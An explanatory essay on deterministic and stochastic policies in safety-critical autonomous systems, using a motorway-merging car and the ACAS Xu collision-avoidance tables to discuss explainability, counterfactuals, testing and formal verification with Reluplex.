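# Deterministic policies and explainability in safety-critical autonomous systems

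## What is a deterministic policy?

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it knows. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same situation. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a situation and chooses one at random according to those probabilities. Both terms are standard in control theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its policy through trial and reward. They apply to thermostats as well as self-driving cars.

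When a machine can kill people, the choice between a deterministic and a stochastic policy is partly a question of accountability. After a crash, investigators ask why the vehicle acted as it did, and passengers ask the same about a sudden stop. Certifiers ask in advance. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional assurance methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. Research papers often respond by ruling out randomness. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) calls stochastic controllers undesirable in practice for their "lack of robustness, safety, and traceability", and gives autonomous driving as one example. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro,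 Cesani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about real-world problems in general. Both papers assume this and prove results about learning algorithms, so they are good evidence that engineers believe it but rather weak evidence that it is correct.

### A car, a gap and a Markov decision process

A car on an on-ramp has to join a motorway before its lane runs out. When a gap appears in the traffic, the car can merge into it or continue along the ramp and wait for a better one. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, a 2025 paper, treats this as a yes-or-no choice at each step, except that a car that reaches the end of its lane without finding an acceptable gap must change lanes anyway.

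The standard model of such a sequence of choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Quer and Ribera Borrell, 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the time steps at which the system acts, a transition probability p(s′|s, a) and a reward r(s, a). The state s is everything relevant to what happens next. On the ramp, it includes the car's position and speed, the length of the gap, the speeds of the vehicles at either end of it, and whether the driver behind intends to yield. The transition probability is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action.

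A real car never has the whole state, only an observation, which is the part its sensors can measure. No sensor measures another driver's intention, so *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of on-ramp merging with several learning vehicles, uses a partially observable version of the MDP. Textbooks are often looser. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses s for "a state or observation". The difference matters when the past carries information. A driver who has been slowing down for two seconds is probably about to yield, but a memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, can't take those two seconds into account.

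The reward is a number that the designers attach to each step. In the merging experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), a collision costs 320 points; otherwise the car receives a weighted sum with 30 per cent of the weight on a signal that it has completed the merge. The return adds up the rewards along the whole drive, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

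G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a collision five steps ahead contributes 0.9⁵ × (−320), or about −189, to the return as seen from now.

A policy with a higher expected return is better. Suppose a completed merge earns 10 points, a collision loses 320, and waiting for a later gap has an expected return of 6. If merging now carries a 1 per cent risk of collision, its expected return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 320 = 6.7, so the car should merge. At a 2 per cent risk, the expected return falls to 3.4, so the car should wait. The two actions have equal expected returns at a risk of about 1.2 per cent. Choosing the action with the highest expected return in each state gives a deterministic policy, and in a finite, fully observed MDP with discounted rewards, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

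### The same gap, one hundred times

Suppose now that exactly the same state comes up 100 times, with a gap of 30 metres. Mathematicians write a deterministic policy as a function μ from states to actions, and the car takes the action

a = μ(s).

If μ(s) is "merge", the car merges 100 times. A stochastic policy π gives every action a probability, and the car draws its action:

a ~ π(·|s),

where the tilde means "drawn from" and the dot stands for all the actions available. If π(merge|s) is 0.7 and π(wait|s) is 0.3, the car merges about 70 times. The count will vary, and in roughly 19 out of 20 such series it will lie between 61 and 79. An engineer who knows π perfectly can predict the proportion but not the next decision.

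Formally, a deterministic policy is a special case of a stochastic policy, in which π(a|s) is 1 for the action μ(s) and 0 for every other action, so drawing from π always gives μ(s). *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) defines determinism as a distribution with all its mass on one point, and extends the definition to policies that depend on the whole history of observations. A stochastic policy can therefore be nearly deterministic. A policy that merges with probability 0.999 would merge every time in about nine out of ten series of 100 decisions, and an observer could not tell it from μ by watching one of those series.

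When the action is a quantity, such as an acceleration, a stochastic policy is usually written as a = μ(s) + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero. Montenegro and colleagues describe a common practice in which developers train with the noise on, because a system has to try different actions to learn which are good, and then switch it off before deployment. Many policies that are deterministic once deployed were therefore stochastic during training.

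A deterministic policy fixes only the choice of action. The outcome can still vary because the transitions are probabilistic, so the driver behind may brake sharply in some of the 100 identical merges and not react at all in others. The car's actions can also look random to someone watching from the roadside. Suppose a car merges whenever its measured gap exceeds 30 metres, the true gap is 30.5 metres, and the sensor error has a standard deviation of half a metre. The measurement will exceed the threshold about 84 times in 100. The car's behaviour is therefore random given the true state, even though the policy is a fixed function of the observation.

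### Where in the vehicle the decision falls

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. The task includes steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling, according to a UN News (2026) report on the June adoption of a UN regulation on such systems.

The system works in stages. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to build a picture of the road and locate the car in it. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses the route, then the behaviour (merge or wait), then the exact path and speed. Control turns that path into steering and braking. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, groups prediction with perception in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), but its sequence is much the same.

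The merging policy is part of behaviour planning. It takes its input from earlier stages, which often use neural networks. If the perception stage estimates a 30-metre gap as 28 metres, a deterministic planner will make the same decision every time it receives that wrong estimate. Calling a vehicle "deterministic" is therefore rather vague unless one specifies which stage is deterministic.

Each system also has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road and traffic features. ASAM, an automotive standards association, gives as examples a low-speed shuttle on predefined urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system restricted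 to dry four-lane divided roads. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says the developer must show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by attaining a minimum-risk condition. The mapping μ does not itself detect such a change, so if heavy rain starts on the ramp, it will still return "merge" or "wait".

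### Four properties under one word

The word "deterministic" is used in several senses, sometimes within a single document. The International Transport Forum calls symbolic AI deterministic because people write its rules. It calls machine learning non-deterministic on the grounds that such systems may behave differently "even if they are presented with the same sensor inputs". It also warns that an AI code base may rewrite itself after certification, which is a different problem. The claim about sensor inputs is too broad. A trained network with fixed parameters does arithmetic on its inputs, so the same inputs give the same output unless something else changes the result, such as a random draw, a change in timing or an update.

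Four properties need to be kept apart:

- **No random draw.** The policy assigns one action to each state. This is the strict sense, and the only one in which "deterministic policy" appears from here on.
- **Repeatable execution.** The same recorded inputs give the same outputs each time the software runs.
- **Frozen parameters.** The policy no longer changes once it is in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation, and wants separate assurance methods for each.
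- **Hand-written rules.** People wrote the policy down, and no algorithm derived it from data.

None of the four guarantees another. The table gives a counterexample for each pair.

| The system has | The system lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable execution | No random draw | A planner draws "merge" or "wait" at 70 to 30, using a recorded random seed |
| Frozen parameters | No random draw | A finished network never changes but still samples its actions |
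| Hand-written rules | No random draw | Two cars stop for each other, and a written rule makes each wait a random time before moving |
| Frozen parameters | Repeatable execution | A finished network receives its camera images in a different order from run to run |
| Repeatable execution | Hand-written rules | A trained network performs its arithmetic in a fixed order on one processor |
| Hand-written rules | Frozen parameters | A written rule raises its own minimum gap each time the car behind brakes hard |

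The planner with the recorded seed is the least intuitive of these. A stochastic policy can be rewritten as an ordinary function with one extra input, a = f(s, z), where z is a random number. For the merging car, z could be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the car would merge if z is below 0.7. Anyone who has logged both s and z can reproduce the decision exactly. *Retriever* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2026) builds this idea into a programming framework for robots, in which a replay gives the same result if the log holds the inputs each module consumed, the times at which it ran and the outcomes of any random draws. It records times because many robot programs depend on how the computer schedules its tasks, so a run can be hard to reproduce even when no module draws at random. If traceability means being able to reconstruct what the system computed, a stochastic policy with a good log may be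 more traceable than a deterministic policy without one.

### Interpretability and explainability

Understanding a decision takes more than reconstructing it. Interpretability is the degree to which the parts of a model can be given a meaning that people understand. Explainability is the ability to state, in terms people understand, the factors that led to a particular output. Both definitions follow the International Transport Forum's glossary, which takes them from published standards.

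Suppose the merging policy consists of three written rules: wait if the gap is under 28 metres; wait if the car behind is closing at more than 3 metres per second; otherwise merge. Each number has a plain meaning, and a reader can explain any merge from the rules. A network of ten million weights that makes the same choices is just as deterministic, but no single weight means anything to a reader. An engineer may still be able to explain one of the network's decisions, for instance by showing that it would have waited if the car behind had been closing faster, which would make the network explainable to a limited degree but not very interpretable.

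Usage is unsettled here as well. In its main text, the International Transport Forum uses "interpretability" first for understanding an algorithm by reading its code, and later for measuring how much each input influenced an output. The second use is closer to its own definition of explainability. The Forum also gives an example of how such measurements can fall short. In an image classifier, nearly the same part of a photograph correlated strongly with two entirely different conclusions, so identifying that part did not explain why the classifier reached one conclusion rather than the other.

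Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who needs it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) reports that EASA, the European aviation regulator, separates three kinds of explanation: for a system's developers, for the people who use it in operation, and for those who govern and maintain it afterwards. A developer debugging the merging car may want the values that the planner assigned to "merge" and "wait". The passenger probably wants one sentence about the lorry behind, and a crash investigator needs a record that is still reliable months later.

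## Is a fixed mapping easier to explain?

The merging car reaches a 30-metre gap and waits, and a passenger asks why it didn't go. If the car runs a deterministic policy μ, there are four reasons to expect a good answer: engineers can replay the decision, trace it to a reason, and say what the car would have done at a larger gap, and people who ride in the car or drive near it can learn what it will do. Suppose the car instead runs the same stochastic policy π as before, which waits at this gap with probability 0.3. Waiting is then the less likely action, which makes it hard to explain.

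### Replaying the decision

To find out why the car waited under μ, an engineer can load the recorded state, run the policy and get "wait" again. She can then step through the calculation, change a line of code and see whether the car now merges. Under π, the car waits in only about 30 of 100 reruns from the same state. If it merges after she changes the code, she can't tell whether her change worked or the policy happened to sample "merge".

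Logging the random number z removes this difficulty, as recording the seed did for the planner. The car merges only when z is below 0.7, so if the log records z = 0.81, the car waits in every rerun. Zhao and colleagues prove that a full log of this kind determines the entire sequence of outputs, even for a robot built from many modules, provided that the program and its initial internal state stay the same. Some modules call a large model that may answer differently each time, so the replay uses the logged answer instead of calling the model again.

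Replaying a deterministic policy also requires nearly everything in such a log. An engineer can't replay μ without the recorded state, including the planner's memory of the last two seconds if it keeps one. A random policy adds perhaps one number per decision. The arithmetic in a real vehicle may not repeat exactly, but that problem affects both kinds of policy. The need for replay therefore justifies careful logging but is only a weak argument for determinism.

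### A cause and a reason

The logged number will satisfy the engineer but probably not the passenger, who expected to hear about the lorry behind. She also asked a contrastive question, why the car waited rather than merged, and the right explanation depends on the alternative. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* illustrates this with the bank robber Willy Sutton. Sutton may have robbed the bank rather than the candy store because the bank had more money, and the bank rather than the bar because bar owners keep weapons at hand. Similarly, a fast lorry might explain why the car waited rather than merged, but not why it waited rather than braked.

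Philosophers disagree about whether chance outcomes have contrastive explanations. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. A contrastive question asks for the part of that history that would have been missing if the alternative had happened. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains also played a part, but it doesn't answer the question because it would have helped bring him to the other places too. With a chance event, the whole history up to the outcome would have been the same either way. Lewis concludes that we can explain chance events but can never explain why one outcome occurred rather than the other, whatever their probabilities. If π draws by genuine chance, the gap, the lorry and the 70–30 split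 are all part of the history of the wait, but would have been part of the history of a merge too.

We can still ask why the car waited. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, describes a form the answer could take. It has four parts: a law, derived from a theory of the mechanism, that gives the chance of the outcome; the facts of the case; the probability that follows from them; and a note in parentheses that the outcome occurred. Railton's example is a uranium-238 nucleus, with a mean life of 6.5 billion years, that happens to decay within a very short interval. We can derive the tiny probability of this from physical theory, and in Railton's view that explains the decay completely. To demand more is to demand "chances without chance". For the car, the answer would be: the policy waits with probability 0.3 in this state; the car was in this state;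 (and it waited). A certifier might accept that, but a passenger probably wouldn't, even though on Railton's account it explains an unlikely wait just as well as a likely merge.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls Lewis's sort of compromise untenable: if chance outcomes have explanations at all, they have contrastive explanations too. As Sober reports his test, a factor X is relevant to the question "why E rather than A?" when

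Pr(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ Pr(E | E or A),

with background assumptions held fixed. In words, given that one of the two happened, X changes the probability that it was E. Suppose the car waits at half of all the gaps it meets but at only 30 per cent of 30-metre gaps. The size of the gap then passes the test. But it passes by making the wait *less* likely, and it would be very odd to tell the passenger that the car waited because the gap was 30 metres. Sober makes the general objection that any X which passes the test for "why E rather than A?" also passes it for "why A rather than E?", so passing cannot be enough for an explanation.

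Sober's proposal is stricter. To explain why E happened rather than A, X must describe what caused E and prevented A, and must make E more probable than A. The state can therefore explain why the car merged rather than waited (0.7 against 0.3), but never why it waited rather than merged. In a typical series of 100 identical gaps, Lewis would allow no contrastive explanations, Sober would allow about 70, and Hitchcock would allow all 100 if the gap changed the odds. Under the deterministic policy μ, Sober would allow all 100 too. He also proves that a true deterministic theory explains every true "E rather than A" statement about a given set of outcomes, and that a true probabilistic theory never explains more and often explains fewer. This is the best philosophical support for the engineers' preference, but it depends on Sober's probability requirement, which Lewis would reject as too weak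 and Hitchcock as too strict.

Most software draws its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random but are determined by the seed. Railton limits his model to truly indeterministic processes, so it doesn't apply to a car that uses such a generator. The state and the number z = 0.81 were together a sufficient cause of the wait. Citing both even meets Lewis's standard for a contrastive answer, since a number above 0.7 would not have been part of the causal history of a merge. It also meets Sober's standard, since the state and the number together make the wait certain.

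So the log restores a contrastive cause as well as a record of what happened, but it does not restore a reason, in the sense of a consideration that counted in favour of waiting. The number has no connection with the gap or the lorry, and the generator would have produced the same number on an empty road. Lewis counts this among the ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory, since true information may still not be the kind the recipient wants. A designer may be able to justify the practice of drawing with a 70–30 split, but that would not give a reason for the result of this particular draw.

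A deterministic policy can have the same defect. With the rewards used earlier, merging and waiting have equal expected returns when the collision risk is about 1.2 per cent. μ must still return one of them, and a common way to program it is to take whichever action comes first in the list. If "wait" comes first, the car waits every time, and the true explanation for the passenger is that the programmer listed "wait" before "merge". Determinism guarantees that the state fixes the action, but whether there is a reason for that action depends on what the mapping contains.

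### What if the gap had been larger?

Many people explain a decision by saying what would have changed it. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) uses structural causal models to build a general account of such explanations for AI. In these models, each variable is a function of its causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. To answer a "what if" question, an engineer keeps the noise the same, changes one cause and recomputes. Because μ chooses without noise, the engineer can simply change the gap from 30 to 36 metres, run μ again and get one answer.

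Another way to explain an action is to find the smallest change in the input that would have produced a different one. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, do this for learned drivers on a simulated highway. They train a network to drive from bird's-eye images, then train a much smaller network to imitate it from a list of vehicle positions and speeds. Using the small network, they calculate the smallest change to the list that would produce the action they specify, then check that the original network would change its action too. They need the second network because the same calculation on raw images tends to produce changes that people wouldn't notice. They also tried two earlier methods that generate new images, and one of them placed vehicles off the road.

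For a stochastic policy, a similar search could find the smallest change that makes merging the most probable action. This is useful, but the passenger asked about one occasion, when the car waited at 30 metres. If π would merge with probability 0.9 at 36 metres, would the car have merged on that occasion had the distance been 36 metres?

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, offer a way to define the answer. Their own subject is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating from old records how a different policy would have done, but the construction works for any choice among a finite number of outcomes. It gives each action i its own noise term gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. The car then takes the action with the largest value of

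log π(i|s) + gᵢ.

The Gumbel distribution has the convenient property that action i comes out on top with probability exactly π(i|s), so the car behaves just as before. The counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. Use what happened. The car waited, which rules out every combination of noise terms that would have put "merge" on top.
2. Change the state. Replace the probabilities for the 30-metre gap with those for the 36-metre gap, 0.9 and 0.1.
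3. Recompute. Add the noise terms that survived the first step to the new log probabilities, and count how often "merge" now comes out on top.

With only two actions, this gives the same answer as the simple rule with z. The car waited, so z was between 0.7 and 1. At the larger gap, it would have merged if z were below 0.9. That covers two-thirds of the range, so the chance that it would have merged is about 67 per cent.

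The chance is different under other assumptions. If the car would have made a fresh draw at the larger gap, the chance is 90 per cent. If the rule had reversed at the larger gap, so that the car merged whenever z was *above* 0.1, the chance is 100 per cent, because every z between 0.7 and 1 is above 0.1. Under all of these assumptions, the car merges at 70 per cent of 30-metre gaps and 90 per cent of 36-metre gaps. Nobody can tell from driving data which assumption is correct, however much data they have, because nobody can observe the same moment at both gaps.

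Oberst and Sontag exclude the reversed rule with a condition they call counterfactual stability, which allows an outcome to change only to an alternative whose probability has risen relative to that of the actual outcome. Under the reversed rule, one in seven of the cars that merged at 30 metres would have waited at 36 metres, even though the larger gap made merging more likely. Most people would find that absurd, which is some reason to adopt the condition, but the condition is an assumption about the mechanism, not a finding. With three or more actions, models other than Gumbel-max can satisfy it.

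Engineers can work out what the car itself would have chosen in a different situation, because they wrote the sampling code and can read it. If the logged random number is z = 0.81 and the code merges below 0.9 in that situation, the car would have merged. But this answer can depend on trivial details of the code. Suppose the car can merge, wait or brake, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a lorry slightly closer behind would have made them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The code divides the range from 0 to 1 among the actions in the order it lists them, and the logged number is 0.4, so the car merged. With the closer lorry, the car would have waited if the list is "merge, wait, brake", but braked if it is "merge, brake, wait". The two programs give different answers even though their probabilities are identical in every state.

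μ has this advantage only for questions about the car's action. Someone who asks whether the larger gap would have prevented a crash also needs to know what the driver behind would have done, and no log records the random factors that affected that driver. The answer therefore depends on the same unverifiable assumptions, whichever policy the car was running.

### Predicting the car

An observer who knows π perfectly and always guesses "merge" at this gap will be right 70 per cent of the time. If she instead guesses "merge" at random with probability 0.7, she will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An observer who knows μ and can see the state will always be right.

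People on the road, however, know neither policy in full and don't see the state, so they have to form a rough idea of each policy from a few encounters. A deterministic policy whose threshold shifts with a dozen variables may look erratic to them, while a stochastic policy that merges with probability 0.95 at any gap over 28 metres would be easy to learn and only occasionally surprising. Predictability therefore depends on how simple the mapping is as well as on whether it is random.

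In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues mention stochastic policies as one reason learned agents are hard to explain. Their tool estimates the expected reward and the expected risk of breaking a safety constraint for each action in each situation. It adds these estimates to a graph in which each node is a group of similar situations and each arrow shows an action and its probability of leading to the next group. In a user study with nine conditions, people understood agents better from a graph of the whole policy than from explanations of single decisions. Adding the risk estimates to an existing kind of graph left comprehension about the same but helped people find and fix faults.

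The nine conditions varied the kind of explanation and the method used to make the agent safer, but not whether the agent chose at random, so the results don't show how randomness affects an observer's understanding. They do suggest that an overview of a policy helps more than an account of one decision. This is relevant to random policies because an overview can show a 70–30 split as easily as a fixed choice. A direct test of randomness would show one group a merging car with a fixed threshold and another group a car whose threshold varies randomly around the same value, then ask both groups to predict the car's next decision.

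### Unreadable functions and readable mixtures

The arguments for μ are most persuasive when μ is short. Engineers can replay the decisions of the earlier network of ten million weights and get one answer to every "what if" question, but they cannot learn from either what the network responds to in general. A collision-avoidance table for aircraft is also a fixed mapping, but it has far too many entries for anyone to read.

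Some stochastic policies, on the other hand, are explainable by design. Schier, Schubert and Rosenhahn, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Greater Transparency*, a summary from the L3S research centre in Hanover, describe a policy that splits the observation into parts and gives each part a small policy of its own. The overall policy is a mixture, that is, a weighted average of the probabilities from these components. With two components it has the form

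π(a|s) = w₁π₁(a|s₁) + w₂π₂(a|s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the parts of the observation and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1.

Suppose an invented merging car has two components. One uses only the gap and merges with probability 0.8, and the other uses only the vehicle behind and merges with probability 0.3. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the car merges with probability 0.64 + 0.06 = 0.7, as before. An engineer can now also divide the 0.3 probability of waiting into 0.16 from the gap component and 0.14 from the rear component. The vehicle behind accounts for nearly half of the tendency to wait, despite its component's small weight. If the software first picks a component at random and then draws an action from it, the log can also record which component produced the wait. A passenger could then be told that the car was responding to the lorry behind. This explanation refers to the road, but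 nothing about the road explains why the software picked that component.

Schier and colleagues report that their method performs competitively with standard policies and in some cases better, including in automotive tasks, and that its explanations are faithful and easy to read. These are the developers' own claims, but the design is still a counterexample to the view that a policy must be deterministic to be explainable. It is less clear whether its explanations would satisfy a crash investigator.

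### What studies of driving explanations have measured

Most research on explaining self-driving cars does not address whether a fixed mapping is easier to explain. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews work on end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Such a system may have no separate planning stage that outputs decisions such as "merge" or "wait". Without that stage, logs contain less information about the system's decisions, so more of the explanation has to be reconstructed.

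Some of the work Atakishiyev and colleagues describe measures the influence of inputs. Cui and colleagues trained a simulated car to follow another, with three possible actions (slow down, keep speed, speed up), and analysed it with SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs according to each one's average contribution. The car's own forward speed, the distance to the car ahead and that car's forward speed mattered most for all three actions. The other two inputs had little effect, and Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest dropping them. Ranking inputs this way helps developers, but it doesn't show what would have changed a particular decision.

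Other studies measured what people feel or expect. Kim and colleagues showed passengers explanations on a windscreen display, in a laboratory and on real roads. Explanations that adapted to the level of risk worked better when passengers had a lot of information to take in, and they raised trust and perceived safety. Another study surveyed 296 people about an empty self-driving car that hits a girl with no witnesses. Of these respondents, 97 per cent expected the software to be aware of the collision, and 94 per cent expected it to stop the car there. Atakishiyev and colleagues infer that investigators of such a crash would need an accurate log of actions and explanations. Trust and expectations are worth measuring, but passengers can trust a false explanation.

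Atakishiyev and colleagues show how such an explanation can arise. They gave Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, six recorded driving scenes of 4 to 12 seconds each and asked it to explain the car's actions. It explained three scenes correctly. In another, the car was turning right, but the researchers asked why it was turning left, and the model replied that it was turning left to avoid oncoming traffic. Asked a misleading question about a scene with no traffic light, the model described a red one. In the last scene, the car drove through a red light, and the model said the light had turned green. The researchers chose the scenes and meant some of the questions to mislead, so the experiment shows that these errors happen but not how often. Video-LLaVA had only the recording and the question, not the driving system's calculations, so a deterministic driving policy would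 not have prevented any of these errors.

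## Is a fixed mapping easier to test and verify?

Before anyone rides in an autonomous car, certifiers can test its policy by running it in chosen situations and recording what happens. They can also verify it formally by proving mathematically that it has some property in every situation of a given kind. A deterministic policy has an advantage in both, though in testing the advantage disappears once the scenarios are random.

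### How many runs?

If a simulator reproduces runs exactly, which real simulators don't always do, an engineer needs only one run to test the deterministic policy μ in a specific scenario. For example, if the car merges safely into the 30-metre gap with a lorry behind it, it will do so in every rerun.

One run of a stochastic policy settles much less. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs will pass 100 runs in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the engineer needs so many passes in a row that a policy with failure rate p would achieve them at most 5 per cent of the time:

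(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 runs with no failures. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 runs with no failures, or about 47,400 in total if one run fails.

Repeating the scenario is an inefficient way to test a random policy, however. If the car makes only one decision, the engineer can force it to merge in one run and to wait in another. If only the merge ends in a crash, the failure probability is exactly π(merge|s), or 0.7, and she has found it in two runs. Longer scenarios can require many more runs, because ten yes-or-no decisions can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of actions, while μ still needs only one run.

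No road presents exactly the same scenario twice. A pass at 30 metres doesn't guarantee a pass at 30.1 metres, since μ may switch from "wait" to "merge" between them. Engineers therefore also draw scenarios at random from a model of traffic, with random sensor errors and random reactions from other drivers, and estimate the overall failure rate. In such a test, it doesn't matter whether a failure came from the driver behind or from the policy's own draw. Each run fails with the same overall probability p, so the engineer needs 29,956 passes whether she tests μ or π. A fixed policy saves runs when she tests one exact scenario, but not when she estimates a failure rate for a fleet.

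### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. It starts from a property, which is a requirement on the output for every input in a given region. For the merging car, one property could be "at every gap from 20 to 24 metres, the car waits".

Many neural networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Suppose a toy network with three ReLUs receives the gap g in metres and merges whenever the score

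y = max(0, g − 20) − max(0, g − 22) + 2 max(0, g − 28) − 3

is above zero. One quick way to check the property is to propagate bounds through the network. Between 20 and 24 metres, the first unit gives a value from 0 to 4, the second a value from 0 to 2, and the third gives 0. The score therefore can't exceed 4 − 0 + 0 − 3 = 1. This bound is above zero, so it doesn't rule out a merge. It is too loose because it combines the first unit's value at 24 metres with the second unit's value at 20.

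A slower but exact method is to check the cases where a unit is on and where it is off separately. Below 22 metres, the second unit is off and y = g − 23, which is at most −1. From 22 to 24 metres, both of the first two units are on, the gap cancels out, and y = −1. The score is negative in both cases, which proves the property. If the region had extended to 29 metres, this method would have produced a counterexample, because at that gap y = 1 and the car merges.

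Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Their algorithm avoids checking most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. Their values may temporarily not satisfy the ReLU function, and the algorithm corrects them as it goes. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting that unit five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

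### A table for avoiding aircraft

The best-known test of these methods is on ACAS X, a family of systems, developed under the FAA's lead, that advise an aircraft how to avoid colliding with another. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the version for airliners. Its designers modelled an encounter as an MDP, with probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. They solved the MDP offline, first to minimise near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and then to avoid disturbing pilots with unnecessary advice. The solution is a table of scores for the possible advisories, which the system looks up in flight.

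Anyone with the table can look up the scores for a given state but can't tell from them whether following the advice will keep the aircraft apart, because that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. The table also omits the probabilities and penalties that made one advisory score better than another.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore used the equations of motion to work out where each advisory is safe, assuming that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, and proved the result with a theorem prover. When they compared these safe regions with the table, they found that parts of the table were provably safe, but that following it in other situations could lead to a near-collision. They reported these situations to the development team. Some may be harmless, because the real system can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later, which the analysis does not take into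 account.

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic has five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe a state with seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), both speeds and the previous advisory. The table of scores covers 120 million states. Because the sensors are noisy, the system averages the scores over several weighted estimates of the state and then takes the best advisory. This calculation is fixed, so the policy is deterministic.

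The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to imitate the table, and its advisory differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of states. The network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

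In 10 million simulated encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise, the probability of a near-collision was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table and 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks. The difference, about 21 near-collisions in total, may well be due to chance. Comparing the safety of the two policies took millions of runs even though both were fixed.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on an early set of 45 such networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Six of the properties show the range of results.

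| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all 42 | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
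| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

They proved the other four on every network they tested. They judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the table, and they planned to retrain the network. The algorithm uses rounded arithmetic and controls rounding errors without eliminating them, so its proofs are not quite certain.

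These results are far stronger than any number of test runs could give, but the regions they cover can be narrow. In the first row, "close" means 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and "straight ahead" means within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. Larger regions also take longer to verify. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

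### Proofs about decisions and proofs about flights

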